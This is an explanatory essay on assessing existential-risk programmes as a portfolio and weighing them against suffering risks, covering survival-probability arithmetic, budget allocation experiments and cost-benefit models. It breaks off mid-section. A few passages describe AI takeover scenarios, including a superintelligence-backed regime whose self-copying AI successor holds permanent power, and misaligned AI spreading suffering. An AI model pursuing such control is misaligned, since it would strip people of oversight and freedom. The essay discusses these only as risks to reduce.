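# Should existential risk reduction be assessed as a portfolio, and how does it trade off against reducing suffering risks?

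## What are existential risks, suffering risks and a portfolio assessment?

Existential risks are threats that could end human history or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Researchers mostly discuss nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and extreme climate change, and give much less attention to asteroids and supervolcanoes. Governments and philanthropists fund programmes to reduce these risks and usually value each programme separately, by how much risk it removes for its cost. A portfolio assessment instead values a set of programmes by their combined effect. A smaller group of researchers studies suffering risks, or s-risks, which concern how much misery the future might contain. A programme that reduces one kind of risk can leave the other unchanged or increase it.

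### Extinction, existential catastrophe and s-risk

Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out, from any cause, within a stated period. The Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the period matters because humanity will die out eventually, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life. The concern is that this will happen early. "Humanity" also has to include more than Homo sapiens. If our species slowly evolved into another, or if equally intelligent and sentient successors of some other kind took our place, that would not necessarily be bad. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, therefore use "human" for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not.

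Existential risk is the chance of extinction or of any other permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves lists several ways humanity could lose that potential without dying out. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. Extreme climate change might permanently shrink the number of people the Earth can support. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Greaves measures these losses against the "value of the future of humanity", meaning the value that would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. An event that destroys a large part of that value is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies in it. She adds that this measure is useful only to people who think early extinction would be enormously bad, and some do not.

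Estimates of extinction and of existential catastrophe often appear side by side and are easily confused. *The case for reducing existential risks*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that many experts put the chance of extinction within a century at between 1% and 20%. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, but that is for existential catastrophe, which also includes a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

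S-risk is the chance of a future with suffering on a far greater scale than any that has existed on Earth. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) instead defines it in terms of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. Under Baumann's definition, someone who already expects a very bad future would have to exclude some events that involve far more suffering than anything in Earth's history. The Earth-based definition does not depend on forecasts, so it suits comparisons between people who disagree about the future. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* classifies s-risks by origin. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing some large-scale goal, agential s-risks come from deliberate harm by beings who control many resources, and natural s-risks arise without any agent's involvement.

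Three cases show how these categories overlap.

An engineered virus that killed every human would cause extinction without creating an s-risk. Many people would die painfully, and wild animals would go on suffering as they do now, but no later civilisation would exist to multiply suffering across other planets.

A civilisation with a very large population could survive and mostly flourish, yet still contain great suffering. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of 10³⁰ lives for a future in which civilisation settles the Solar System and much of its population consists of sentient digital minds. If one life in a billion were unrelieved misery, there would be 10²¹ miserable lives, or roughly ten billion for every human ever born. Almost everyone in that future would flourish, so on the usual reading humanity would have kept its potential and no existential catastrophe would have happened.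 Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for such misery would interpret "potential" differently and call that future an existential catastrophe.

A permanent dystopia can be both an existential catastrophe and an s-risk. In one scenario that Greaves and MacAskill describe, an authoritarian state is the first to build artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually every domain, and uses this lead to dominate the world. AI police and an AI army end rebellions and coups. Before the leader dies, he hands control to an AI system that shares his goals and never ages, because it can copy itself. A regime like this might settle space and keep an enormous workforce. Even if most of those lives are merely drab and unfree, the outcome is an existential catastrophe because humanity has lost its potential. It is also an s-risk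 if most of them are wretched, since the suffering would be vast.

### Expected value and marginal value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an example from 80,000 Hours, 10 billion people are alive in the middle of the century, and a 3% chance that everyone dies amounts to 300 million expected deaths. The catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one, so the figure is not a prediction of the death toll, but it puts an unlikely disaster on the same scale as a smaller, certain one.

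Marginal value is what the next unit of spending adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first billion dollars lowers the 3% risk to 2.8% and the second lowers it to 2.7%. The first billion prevents 20 million expected deaths and the second 10 million. A donor deciding whether to give the second billion should use the 10 million figure, not the average of 15 million. Greaves and MacAskill think returns usually diminish, because sensible funders pay for the most cost-effective work first.

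### Notation

Let s1, s2 and so on stand for the probability of surviving each risk within the stated period, and let S stand for the probability of surviving all of them. If the risks are independent, S is the product:

S = s1 × s2 × … × sn

For instance, if s1 = 0.9 and s2 = 0.8, then S = 0.72. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, use this set-up and explain why the probabilities multiply. A person whose house burns down still cares a great deal whether their car is stolen too. But if one catastrophe causes extinction, it matters much less which others would have followed, so the important quantity is the chance that none of them happens.

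Elga and colleagues also assign each risk an addressability (a1, a2 and so on), which measures how much a given sum of money raises the probability of surviving it. Spending v1 on the first risk raises its survival probability from s1 to s1 + a1 × v1. This model ignores diminishing returns within each risk and assumes the risks are independent, although a nuclear war, for example, could wreck the laboratories that would have contained a pandemic. Multiplying the survival probabilities still works if s2 means the probability of surviving the second risk given that humanity has survived the first, but then a single programme may change several of the probabilities at once.

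V is the value of the future if humanity survives. If extinction counts as zero, the expected value of the whole future is S × V. A programme can improve it by raising S or by raising V, and for small changes the gain is roughly

ΔS × V + S × ΔV

where Δ means "the change in". A stockpile of protective equipment against pandemics works mostly through the first term. An effort to stop a future regime from mistreating digital minds works through the second. The permanent dystopia belongs in V and not in S, because people survive it.

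V is an average over very different futures, and much of the disagreement about priorities is about how those futures are distributed. OscarD (2024), in *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, sketches three possible distributions of the future's value. If very bad futures have a significant probability, preventing them or making them milder looks most valuable. If bad futures are very unlikely but good ones range from decent to astronomically good, pushing towards the best of them may matter more than avoiding extinction. If extinction soon is quite likely and the surviving futures are all moderately good, avoiding extinction comes first. OscarD has not seen a particularly strong argument for any one of these distributions and suspects that people rely a lot on intuition to choose between them. That seems right, so two people with identical moral views could still disagree about what to fund.

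### Why some people put survival first and others put suffering first

Longtermists hold that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the future may hold an immense number of people, and that humanity's existence and its extinction are both "persistent states", conditions that tend to last a very long time once the world enters them. A small change now in the probability of extinction therefore has lasting effects. Even on their most restrictive estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, lowering near-term extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives.

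The arithmetic relies on two moral assumptions that Greaves and MacAskill state openly: future lives will on average be well worth living, and the absence of happy people who might have existed is a real loss. Many people reject the second. On a person-affecting view, roughly, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Early extinction is then at worst neutral in itself, because people who are never born are not made worse off.

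Others doubt the first assumption, or give suffering much more weight than happiness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) objects to discussing the future as a choice between extinction and utopia. Survival need not bring utopia, and space colonisation by humans or misaligned AI could produce suffering on a cosmic scale. Downside-focused moral views in practice give priority to preventing very bad outcomes over creating very good ones. On such a view, V may be low or even negative, and if it is negative, raising S does harm. Greaves notes that views that give very strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to count early extinction as bad at all.

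The two camps agree on more than this suggests. Greaves and MacAskill point out that work on superintelligent AI could still be important even if humanity's survival were bad in expectation. In the scenarios they consider, a long-lasting civilisation exists either way, and the work affects how good or bad it is. The work's value therefore lies largely in ΔV.

### Three claims behind the word "portfolio"

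In finance, a portfolio is all of an investor's holdings. In discussions of existential risk, the word refers to three separate claims.

The interaction claim is that programmes' effects depend on one another, so they must be assessed jointly. Elga and colleagues illustrate it with two catastrophes that humanity would survive with probabilities of 4% and 40%. One programme raises the 4% to 9%, and another raises the 40% to 80%. Assessed separately, the second looks far better because it adds 40 percentage points rather than 5. But the first raises the chance of surviving both catastrophes to 3.6% (9% × 40%), and the second only to 3.2% (4% × 80%). Most researchers would give much better odds of survival, and the example shows that the effect exists, not that it is large in practice. Programmes can also interact through their side effects. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported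 risks and disasters*, considers suffering, extinction and the loss of positive value in relation to one another, partly because measures against one risk may increase another.

The aggregation claim holds that we should judge small contributions by what they achieve together. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a philanthropist called Shivani. If a billion dollars lowers the chance of an asteroid collision this century by 1 in 120,000, her $10,000 lowers it by 1 in 12 billion. This is no objection to giving if we judge by expected value, because her share of the benefit matches her share of the cost. But some people think it reasonable to ignore probabilities that small. They would advise Shivani to spend her money elsewhere, and they would have to give the same advice to each of the 100,000 donors whose gifts make up the billion. Supporters of the aggregation claim say we should assess the billion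 dollars as a whole.

The diversification claim is that funders should spread their resources because they are unsure of the facts or of their own values. Investors hold many shares for a similar reason, but the analogy is not enough to justify the claim. A funder who only maximises expected value can be very unsure which programme will work and still put everything into the one with the highest expected return, until diminishing returns make another programme better. Spreading resources beyond that point needs a further justification, such as risk aversion or a principle for dividing resources between moral views.

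A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. The interaction claim may even be a reason not to diversify. In Elga and colleagues' model, the best allocation sometimes gives nothing to a risk. In their first experiment, 783 people divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks, and on average they spread the money more evenly than was optimal. A foundation that distrusts its own estimates might diversify but still add up the effects of its grants, because it thinks every survival probability is close to 1 and multiplying would hardly change the total. Shivani might judge her $10,000 as part of the billion and still believe the whole billion should go to a single cause.

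## How does the value of reducing one extinction risk depend on the others?

Protecting humanity from one catastrophe does not prevent extinction if another catastrophe causes it anyway. In the earlier example, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and an 80% chance of surviving a second, independent risk, so it has a 72% chance of surviving both. Suppose the first risk is this century's pandemics, the second is its nuclear wars, and there are no others. A pandemic programme that raises the 90% to 91% raises the total to 91% × 80% = 72.8%. The gain is 0.8 percentage points rather than a full point because in one fifth of the cases where the programme prevents extinction by pandemic, nuclear war causes extinction anyway.

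In general, raising s1 by x changes total survival from s1 × s2 to (s1 + x) × s2, so the gain is

x × s2

With more than two risks, the gain is x times the product of all the other survival probabilities.

Because the chances of survival multiply, the same improvement is worth more on the risk we are less likely to survive. With an 80% chance of surviving nuclear war and a 90% chance of surviving pandemics, an extra percentage point of nuclear survival adds 0.9 points to the total, while an extra point of pandemic survival adds 0.8. Each programme is also worth more when the others succeed. If diplomacy raised nuclear survival to 95%, a programme that adds a point of pandemic survival would add 0.95 points to the total instead of 0.8.

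Someone who values programmes separately and adds up the results can therefore overestimate or underestimate their combined value. In the example from Elga and colleagues, one programme raises the probability of surviving one risk from 4% to 9%, and another raises the probability of surviving a different risk from 40% to 80%. Together they raise total survival from 1.6% to 7.2%, a gain of 5.6 percentage points. An assessor who ignores the other risk each time will credit the two programmes with 45 points together. A more careful assessor, who takes the other risk into account at its present level, will credit them with 2 points and 1.6 points. That sum of 3.6 is too low because each programme also makes the other more valuable. The missing 2 points are the product of the two improvements (5% × 40%). When each programme adds only one point, the missing term is a hundredth of a point, which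 is negligible.

The total chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. This means we can quickly compare programmes by the proportion by which each raises the chance of surviving its risk. Raising that chance from 4% to 9% multiplies the total by 2.25, while raising it from 40% to 80% only doubles the total.

### The best division of a fixed budget

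Elga and colleagues worked out how to divide a budget T among several independent risks so as to maximise total survival,

(s1 + a1 × v1) × (s2 + a2 × v2) × … × (sn + an × vn)

where, as before, each v is the amount spent on a risk and each a is its addressability. Besides constant returns to spending, they assume that the budget is too small to remove any risk completely.

The answer depends only on the budget and on each risk's "complacency", the ratio s/a, where s is the current probability of surviving the risk and a is the amount each dollar adds to that probability. If humanity has a 30% chance of surviving a risk and every $100 million adds 30 percentage points, the ratio is $100 million, the cost of doubling the survival probability at that rate. (A probability above 50% cannot double, but the ratio still ranks the risks correctly.) A low ratio means that a proportional improvement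 is cheap, either because money is effective against the risk or because the current chance of survival is low.

The money goes first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Each dollar spent there raises that risk's ratio by one dollar, since the survival probability is now higher. Once the ratio has caught up with the next lowest, further money goes equally to both, until they catch up with another risk or the budget runs out. If k risks end up with money and c̄ is the average of their original ratios, each of them receives

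v = T/k + (c̄ − s/a)

and the remaining risks receive nothing. Each funded risk gets an equal share of the budget, plus or minus the distance of its own ratio from the average. The number k is the largest for which all the shares come out positive.

With two risks, both get money only if their ratios differ by less than the total budget. Otherwise the budget runs out before the lower ratio reaches the higher one.

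Splitting is right if, for example, a funder has $100 million, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving one risk and a 45% chance of surviving the other, and the whole budget would add 30 percentage points to either. The ratios are $100 million and $150 million, so they differ by half the budget. The formula assigns $75 million to the more dangerous risk and $25 million to the other, which raises the chance of surviving each to 52.5% and the chance of surviving both to 27.6%. Splitting the money evenly or spending it all on the more dangerous risk would give a 27.0% chance of surviving both.

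Those figures assume that the risks are very high and that money is extremely effective at reducing them. Suppose instead that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving pandemics and a 97% chance of surviving nuclear war, and that $100 million could raise the first to 92% or the second to 98.5%. The ratios are then $4.5 billion and about $6.5 billion. They differ by about twenty times the budget, so all the money should go to reducing pandemic risk. A split would be optimal only if spending the full $100 million on nuclear risk raised the chance of surviving nuclear war by between 2.11 and 2.20 percentage points. If the gain were smaller, all the money should go to pandemic risk, and if it were larger, to nuclear risk.

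This will usually be the case when a budget can raise the chance of survival by only a percentage point or two. The ratios are then fifty or a hundred times the budget, so two of them would differ by less than one budget only by coincidence. The product rule alone therefore seldom gives a funder a reason to divide money among several risks.

### Diminishing returns as the reason to spread

The better reason is that returns diminish. Suppose the two risks and the totals stay the same, but the first $50 million spent on pandemics adds 1.3 points and the next $50 million adds 0.7, while the figures for nuclear war are 1.0 and 0.5. Total survival is then as follows.

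| Use of the $100 million | Constant returns | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Not spent | 87.30% | 87.30% |
| All on pandemics | 89.24% | 89.24% |
| Half on each | 88.95% | 89.47% |
| All on nuclear war | 88.65% | 88.65% |

With diminishing returns, the even split is the best option, and multiplication contributes little to that result. Adding the points instead gives the same ranking, with 2.3 for the split, 2.0 for pandemics alone and 1.5 for nuclear war alone.

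How widely a funder should spread money across risks depends on how quickly returns fall as spending grows. In an article for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different one-off problems. People tend to solve the cheap and valuable problems first, and if costs range over several orders of magnitude, each doubling of total spending brings roughly the same additional benefit. He points to American drug approvals, which have risen roughly linearly while spending on them grew exponentially. He does not expect the law to hold everywhere, since returns may be better than it predicts in very young fields and worse in nearly exhausted ones. One count of leading contributors to scientific fields found a square-root relationship in young fields and a logarithmic one in mature fields.

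None of this evidence comes from extinction risk, where nobody can count the successes, but funders use the assumption anyway. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the foundation Open Philanthropy has written that it treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but it used a flatter curve for GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health. Under logarithmic returns, doubling a field's funding halves the value of the next dollar, and a field that is twice as productive as another at equal funding should receive twice as much. Under the GiveWell curve, doubling the funding lowers the value of the next dollar by only about 23%, and the more productive field should receive about six times as much.

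Toby Ord offers a simpler rule in his book *The Precipice* (2020). If risks are equally tractable, or if we have no idea which are more tractable, he thinks the world should spend on each in proportion to its contribution to total risk. In *A critique of The Precipice*, four participants in a red-teaming exercise object that Ord gives no argument for this rule, and that the article they traced it to states it only as a conjecture. They also doubt that we are so ignorant about tractability, since biological risks are much better understood than the risk from AI.

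The rule does follow if every doubling of spending on a risk removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, and that fraction is the same for all risks. The benefit of the next dollar is then proportional to the remaining risk divided by the money already spent on it. The best allocation makes this benefit equal across risks, so spending must be proportional to the remaining risk. If pandemics still carry a 6% risk and nuclear war 2%, pandemics should get three times as much money. This treats the risks as additive, which is close enough when they are small. The rule fails if the fractions differ between risks or if returns are constant.

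Diminishing returns are also a reason to spread the world's money across fields, but not necessarily a reason for each donor to spread their own. Ord advises donors to work out the ideal global allocation first, then give to bring actual spending closer to it. A donor who gives $10,000 to a field that already receives hundreds of millions barely changes the value of the next dollar, so their most effective gift will usually be to whichever field is furthest below its ideal share.

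### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether people's intuitions match the optimal solution. In total, 2,072 people from the United States passed a check on their attention and understanding. The researchers wrote 120 allocation tasks, each with three risks, and gave each participant in the first experiment six of them. They drew the survival probabilities and addressabilities at random between 1% and 99%, and selected tasks whose best answers ranged from even splits to putting everything on one risk.

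Participants in the first experiment spread the money more evenly than was optimal, as measured by entropy, which is zero when one risk gets everything and about 1.10 when three risks get equal shares. The optimal allocations averaged 0.83, which corresponds to a split of roughly 68, 22 and 10 percent. The participants' average was 1.03, or roughly 50, 30 and 20. Some of the difference may arise because the comparison seems to use the average allocation for each task, which makes disagreement between participants look like diversification. For example, if half the participants put everything on pandemics and the other half on nuclear war, the average is an even split between the two, which nobody chose.

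The participants also paid too little attention to baseline survival. They rightly gave more money to risks where money was more effective, but gave too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers fitted a simple rule of thumb that gives survival and addressability separate weights. For addressability, the weight that best fit the participants' answers was about four fifths of the weight that best fit the optimal answers. For baseline survival, it was only about a quarter. Participants were not simply adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them, because maximising the sum would have meant putting all the money on the most addressable risk, and they did not do that.

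Changing the instructions, in case they had made the calculation too hard, did not improve people's allocations. The first experiment described how much money would reduce the chance of each disaster. In the second, 797 people instead read how much it would increase the chance of avoiding each disaster. Another 492 also saw the number by which the whole budget would multiply each survival probability. That number is enough to rank the risks, because the risk with the highest multiplier always has the lowest s/a. Allocations in both new groups correlated strongly with those in the first experiment (0.83 and 0.90), and people gave baseline survival even less weight than before. The multipliers may have confused people, since 59% of those who saw them failed the check, compared with about a third in each of the other groups.

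The correlations are much better evidence than the paper's finding that average allocations did not differ at all between the three versions. The three shares in every task add up to 100%, so the average share is always one third and that comparison could not have shown a difference.

The paper acknowledges that its participants were ordinary members of the public, and it calls for repeating the study with policymakers. It also acknowledges that constant returns are unrealistic. Spreading too evenly was a mistake within the experiment, because the tasks stated that returns were constant. But people who usually face diminishing returns may have learned a habit that serves them reasonably well elsewhere. A foundation that copied the concentrated optimal allocations from these tasks could easily do worse than one that followed the participants.

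Advisers normally list programmes one by one with the risk reduction each achieves per dollar. That works when benefits add up, but when they multiply, Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete allocations, each labelled with its effect on the chance that any catastrophe happens, so that nobody has to do the multiplication in their head. The table above is a small example. The experiments did not test this format, but it also lets whoever prepares the figures account for diminishing returns.

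### How much the interaction matters when risks are small

Some of the experimental tasks involved extremely dangerous worlds. In the paper's illustrative example, humanity has a 2%, a 9% and a 43% chance of surviving three disasters, so its chance of surviving all three is less than one in a thousand. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that humanity's actual chance of surviving the near term is close to 100%. If so, each improvement is multiplied by a number close to 1, and the total benefit is approximately the sum of the risk reductions. The commenter thought this approximation good enough whenever each risk is at most 10%.

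Elga largely agreed. He compared equal small improvements to two risks and found that improving the one humanity is less likely to survive is more valuable by a factor of s2/s1. Here s1 is the chance of surviving that risk and s2 is the chance of surviving the other. If those chances are 90% and 99%, the improvement to the worse risk is worth 10% more. If they are 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more. He added that Ord makes the same point about very small risks in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. *A critique of The Precipice* describes the book's mathematics of combined risks as "very solid" and credits Ord with bringing out some counterintuitive results.

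Completely removing a large risk is more valuable, relative to removing a small one, than you would expect from their sizes alone. If the risks are 10% and 1%, removing the larger one raises the overall chance of survival by 9.9 percentage points, and removing the smaller one raises it by 0.9. Removing the larger risk is therefore 11 times as valuable, although it is only 10 times as large. If the risks are 90% and 10%, removing the larger one adds 81 points and removing the smaller one adds 1, so removing the larger risk is 81 times as valuable, although it is only 9 times as large.

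So the objection succeeds for anyone who thinks every individual risk is below about 10%, because a correction of 10% is much smaller than the likely error in any estimate of what a programme achieves. The addressability figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and if it is, adjusting for baseline survival will not correct the ranking.

The correction is important for people who think one risk is very large, as some do about AI. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving AI and a 99% chance of surviving pandemics. Work on pandemics then has half the value it would have without AI risk, because half the time AI causes extinction regardless. Raising the chance of surviving AI by one percentage point is therefore worth almost twice as much as raising the chance of surviving pandemics by one point. But the two fields are not simply competitors, because reducing AI risk would make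 work on pandemics more valuable.

Many moderate risks can also have a large combined effect even when no single one does. With ten independent risks of 10% each, cutting any one of them by a percentage point would raise the overall chance of survival by only 0.39 points. This does not change how the ten programmes rank against each other, because each loses the same share of its value. But it matters to a funder comparing any of them with, say, a malaria charity, whose benefits to people alive today come mostly within a few decades.

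### Prevention, response and resilience

The same kind of reasoning applies within a single risk, but there the probabilities that multiply are those of failure. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and eventually recover. A risk causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so its probability is

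p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that prevention fails, g is the chance that response then fails too, and e is the chance that resilience fails after that.

Suppose c is 50%, g is 20% and e is 10%, so that the risk of extinction is 1%. Reducing c by ten percentage points lowers the risk to 0.8%, reducing g by ten points lowers it to 0.5%, and reducing e by ten points eliminates it. But halving any of the three always halves the total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to look for the layer whose failure probability they can halve most often with the money available. Against a large asteroid, for example, they see little point in paying for response, because any impact that causes a catastrophe will almost certainly cause a global one. Money for detecting and deflecting asteroids, or for securing food production after an impact, has better prospects.

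Layers of defence against the same risk partly replace each other, whereas programmes against different risks make each other more valuable. In the example, halving the chance that prevention fails lowers the risk of extinction by half a percentage point, but by only a quarter of a point if someone has already halved the chance that response fails. Better vaccines reduce the value of building refuges against pandemics but increase the value of preventing nuclear war.

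Cotton-Barratt and colleagues still conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers, again because of diminishing returns. They add that this holds only for large budgets, since a small one may run out while one layer is still the best buy. Returns also have to diminish strongly enough that halving a layer's failure rate costs more as spending on it grows. Suppose each $50 million halves the chance that prevention fails, first from 50% to 25% and then to 12.5%. The second $50 million removes fewer percentage points than the first, but it still halves the risk of extinction. If the same halving costs $60 million in the response layer, the funder should keep paying for prevention until the next halving of its failure rate costs more than $60 million.

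The paper does not work out how to divide money between risks, but its formula fits easily into the product rule, with 1 − c × g × e as the survival probability for each risk. Combining the formula with the rule helps to value measures that protect against several risks at once. A nuclear winter and an asteroid impact could both kill people by ruining harvests for years. If each carried a 1% risk of extinction, a food programme that halved the chance of resilience failing against each would add about one percentage point to the overall probability of survival. Halving the chance of an asteroid impact would add about half a point. An assessor who looked only at asteroids would consider the two measures equally good.

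The calculation assumes that strengthening one layer doesn't affect the others. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note, for example, that travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow both the spread of the disease and the research that could have made it survivable.

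## Can programmes that each pass a cost-benefit test fail as a set?

Governments usually judge a safety programme by whether its benefits exceed its costs, but funding every programme that passes can be a mistake. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) study catastrophes that make people poorer, such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism. They find that a society may do best to avert some of these and live with the risk of the others, even when averting any one of them on its own would be worth the cost.

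They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by society's willingness to pay, which is the largest share of consumption that people would permanently give up to remove the threat. The cost is the share people would actually have to give up, modelled as a permanent tax. A programme passes the ordinary test if willingness to pay exceeds the cost.

### An example with two catastrophes

Suppose two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless society averts them, and each will halve consumption. Consumption is 1 today, and at that date it will be 1 if society averts both catastrophes, 0.5 if it averts one and 0.25 if it averts neither. Martin and Pindyck ignore discounting and set welfare in each period at −1 divided by consumption, so a given loss hurts more when people are poorer. This corresponds to a relative risk aversion (η) of 2, where η measures how quickly extra consumption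 loses its value as people get richer.

If society does nothing, welfare is −1 today and −4 later, or −5 in total. Averting one catastrophe for free would raise the total to −3. Giving up 40% of consumption in both periods would bring it back down to −5 (−3/0.6), so society would pay at most 40% to avert one catastrophe. Averting both for free would raise the total to −2, and society would pay at most 60% for that (−2/0.4 = −5). This is less than the 80% obtained by adding the two separate figures.

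Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Both programmes pass the ordinary test, because 40% is more than 35%.

| Catastrophes averted | Future consumption before costs | Share left after costs | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | 100% | −5.00 |
| One | 0.5 | 65% | −4.62 |
| Both | 1 | 42.25% | −4.73 |

Averting exactly one catastrophe is best, though averting both is better than averting neither. The second programme is worth less once the first is in place, because doubling future consumption from 0.25 to 0.5 raises future welfare by 2, while doubling it from 0.5 to 1 raises it by only 1. After averting one catastrophe, people would give up only a third of their remaining consumption to avert the other, which is less than the 35% that the second programme costs.

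This would be true even if the first programme were free, because its success makes the second one poor value. If the first were free, welfare would be −3 with one catastrophe still to come, and paying 35% to avert that catastrophe would lower welfare to −3.08 (−2/0.65).

### Benefits add, costs multiply

In Martin and Pindyck's full model, each type of catastrophe strikes at random at its own average rate, can strike repeatedly, and permanently removes a random fraction of consumption each time. To compare programmes, they convert willingness to pay (w) and cost (τ) into units of utility:

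B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

If η is 2, for example, a willingness to pay of 50% gives a benefit B of 1, and a cost of 20% gives a K of 0.25. The best set of programmes is the one with the highest value of

(1 + B1 + B2 + …) / ((1 + K1) × (1 + K2) × …)

The benefits add because each type of catastrophe strikes independently, so removing one reduces expected damage by the same amount whatever happens to the others. The costs multiply because each tax falls on what is left after the earlier ones.

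It follows that if society is going to avert one catastrophe anyway, averting a second is worthwhile only if

B2/K2 > 1 + B1

The ordinary test only requires the benefit-cost ratio to exceed 1, but the hurdle can rise far above that. In one of the paper's examples, with η at 3, society would pay 60% of consumption to avert one catastrophe and 20% to avert another. Averting the second would cost only 10%, and its ratio of 2.39 passes the ordinary test. But the hurdle is 6.25, so society should not avert it.

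Choosing programmes one at a time, starting with the best, can miss the best set, so the only sure method is to check every combination. Suppose η is 2 and there are three catastrophes. Averting the largest costs a third of consumption, and society would pay half. Averting either of the others costs a fifth, and society would pay three eighths. The largest is the best single choice, with a score of 1.33 on the formula above. Adding one of the smaller ones raises the score to 1.39, but adding both gives only 1.37, so a planner using this method would stop at two. Averting the two smaller catastrophes and accepting the largest would score 1.41.

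When η equals 1, the extra hurdle disappears and the ordinary cost-benefit test works. When η is very high, society should avert exactly one catastrophe.

### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven threats, using what they call "rough numbers". The table gives their inputs and results. Willingness to pay to avert each threat takes the other six into account.

| Catastrophe | Average interval | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Avert? | Willingness to pay, η = 4 | Avert? |
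|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 50 years | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate | 250 years | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 25 years | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 25 years | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 6 years | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 7 years | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
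| Earthquakes | 33 years | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

Averting each of the seven catastrophes on its own passes the ordinary cost-benefit test at both values of η, but society should avert only five of them at one value and four at the other. Climate catastrophe joins the set to avert when η is high because it is rare but severe, and higher risk aversion gives severe losses more weight. Bioterrorism leaves the set because it is more frequent and milder.

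The figures for floods, storms and earthquakes come from data on 196 countries. The rest are largely guesses. For nuclear terrorism, Martin and Pindyck averaged the rates implied by two estimates, one attack about every 14 years and one every 200 years, and rounded the result. For climate, they doubled a mid-range estimate of the cost of complying with the Kyoto Protocol.

The loss from choosing the wrong set is also quite small. With η at 2, the formula's score is the factor by which consumption would have to rise permanently to do people as much good. The best five programmes score about 1.285 and all seven score about 1.273, so a government that funded all seven would lose the equivalent of about 1% of consumption. With η at 4, it would lose about 2%. That is a great deal of money, but changing one of the guessed inputs could easily matter more.

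### When the result applies

The hurdle for each programme is 1 plus the combined benefits of the others, so it is barely above 1 unless those benefits are large relative to society's total consumption. A few enormous programmes can make them that large, and so can many small ones. Suppose η is 2 and society faces many identical threats. If averting each threat costs 1.5% of consumption and society is willing to pay 2%, it should avert only 17 of them. But a ministry or foundation can ignore the effect if its whole programme reduces a risk by a fraction of a percentage point.

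The result also depends on the assumption that catastrophes and taxes change the level of consumption. If both changed its rate of growth instead, the ordinary test would work. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge this but think changes in the growth rate are a much less reasonable way to model costs.

The most important limit of this analysis is that it assumes somebody always survives. A catastrophe leaves people poorer, and they may be struck again. This assumption reverses the effect of background risk, meaning all the risk from sources other than the one a programme addresses. In the example with two catastrophes, a society that faced only one of them would pay 33% of its consumption to avert it, but would pay 40% if it also faced the other.

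Suppose we replace the other catastrophe with a 50% chance that humanity dies out before the future date, leaving nobody to enjoy the consumption that the programme saves. We can ignore the value we give to extinction itself, because it is the same with or without the programme. Welfare is then −2 if society does nothing (−1 today plus half of −2) and −1.5 if it averts the catastrophe for free. Society would now pay at most 25%, since −1.5/0.75 is −2.

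Martin and Pindyck's explanation of background risk shows why the two cases differ. Other catastrophes leave less consumption to protect, which lowers the value of protecting it, but they also leave people poorer, so each remaining unit of consumption matters more to them. The second effect is larger when η is above 1. Extinction leaves no survivors to be poorer, so only the first effect remains, which agrees with the product rule for survival.

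So programmes against separate extinction risks make one another more valuable, unlike Martin and Pindyck's programmes, which do the opposite. If each extinction programme is worth its cost at today's level of background risk, the benefits of the set will be at least as large as the sum of the benefits estimated separately. The set could still fail because each successive tax hurts more than the last, but only if the programmes took a large share of consumption.

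### Catastrophes that kill

Including deaths in Martin and Pindyck's model does not by itself bring it closer to the extinction case. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), they consider pandemics that kill part of the population and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. They value the deaths using the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

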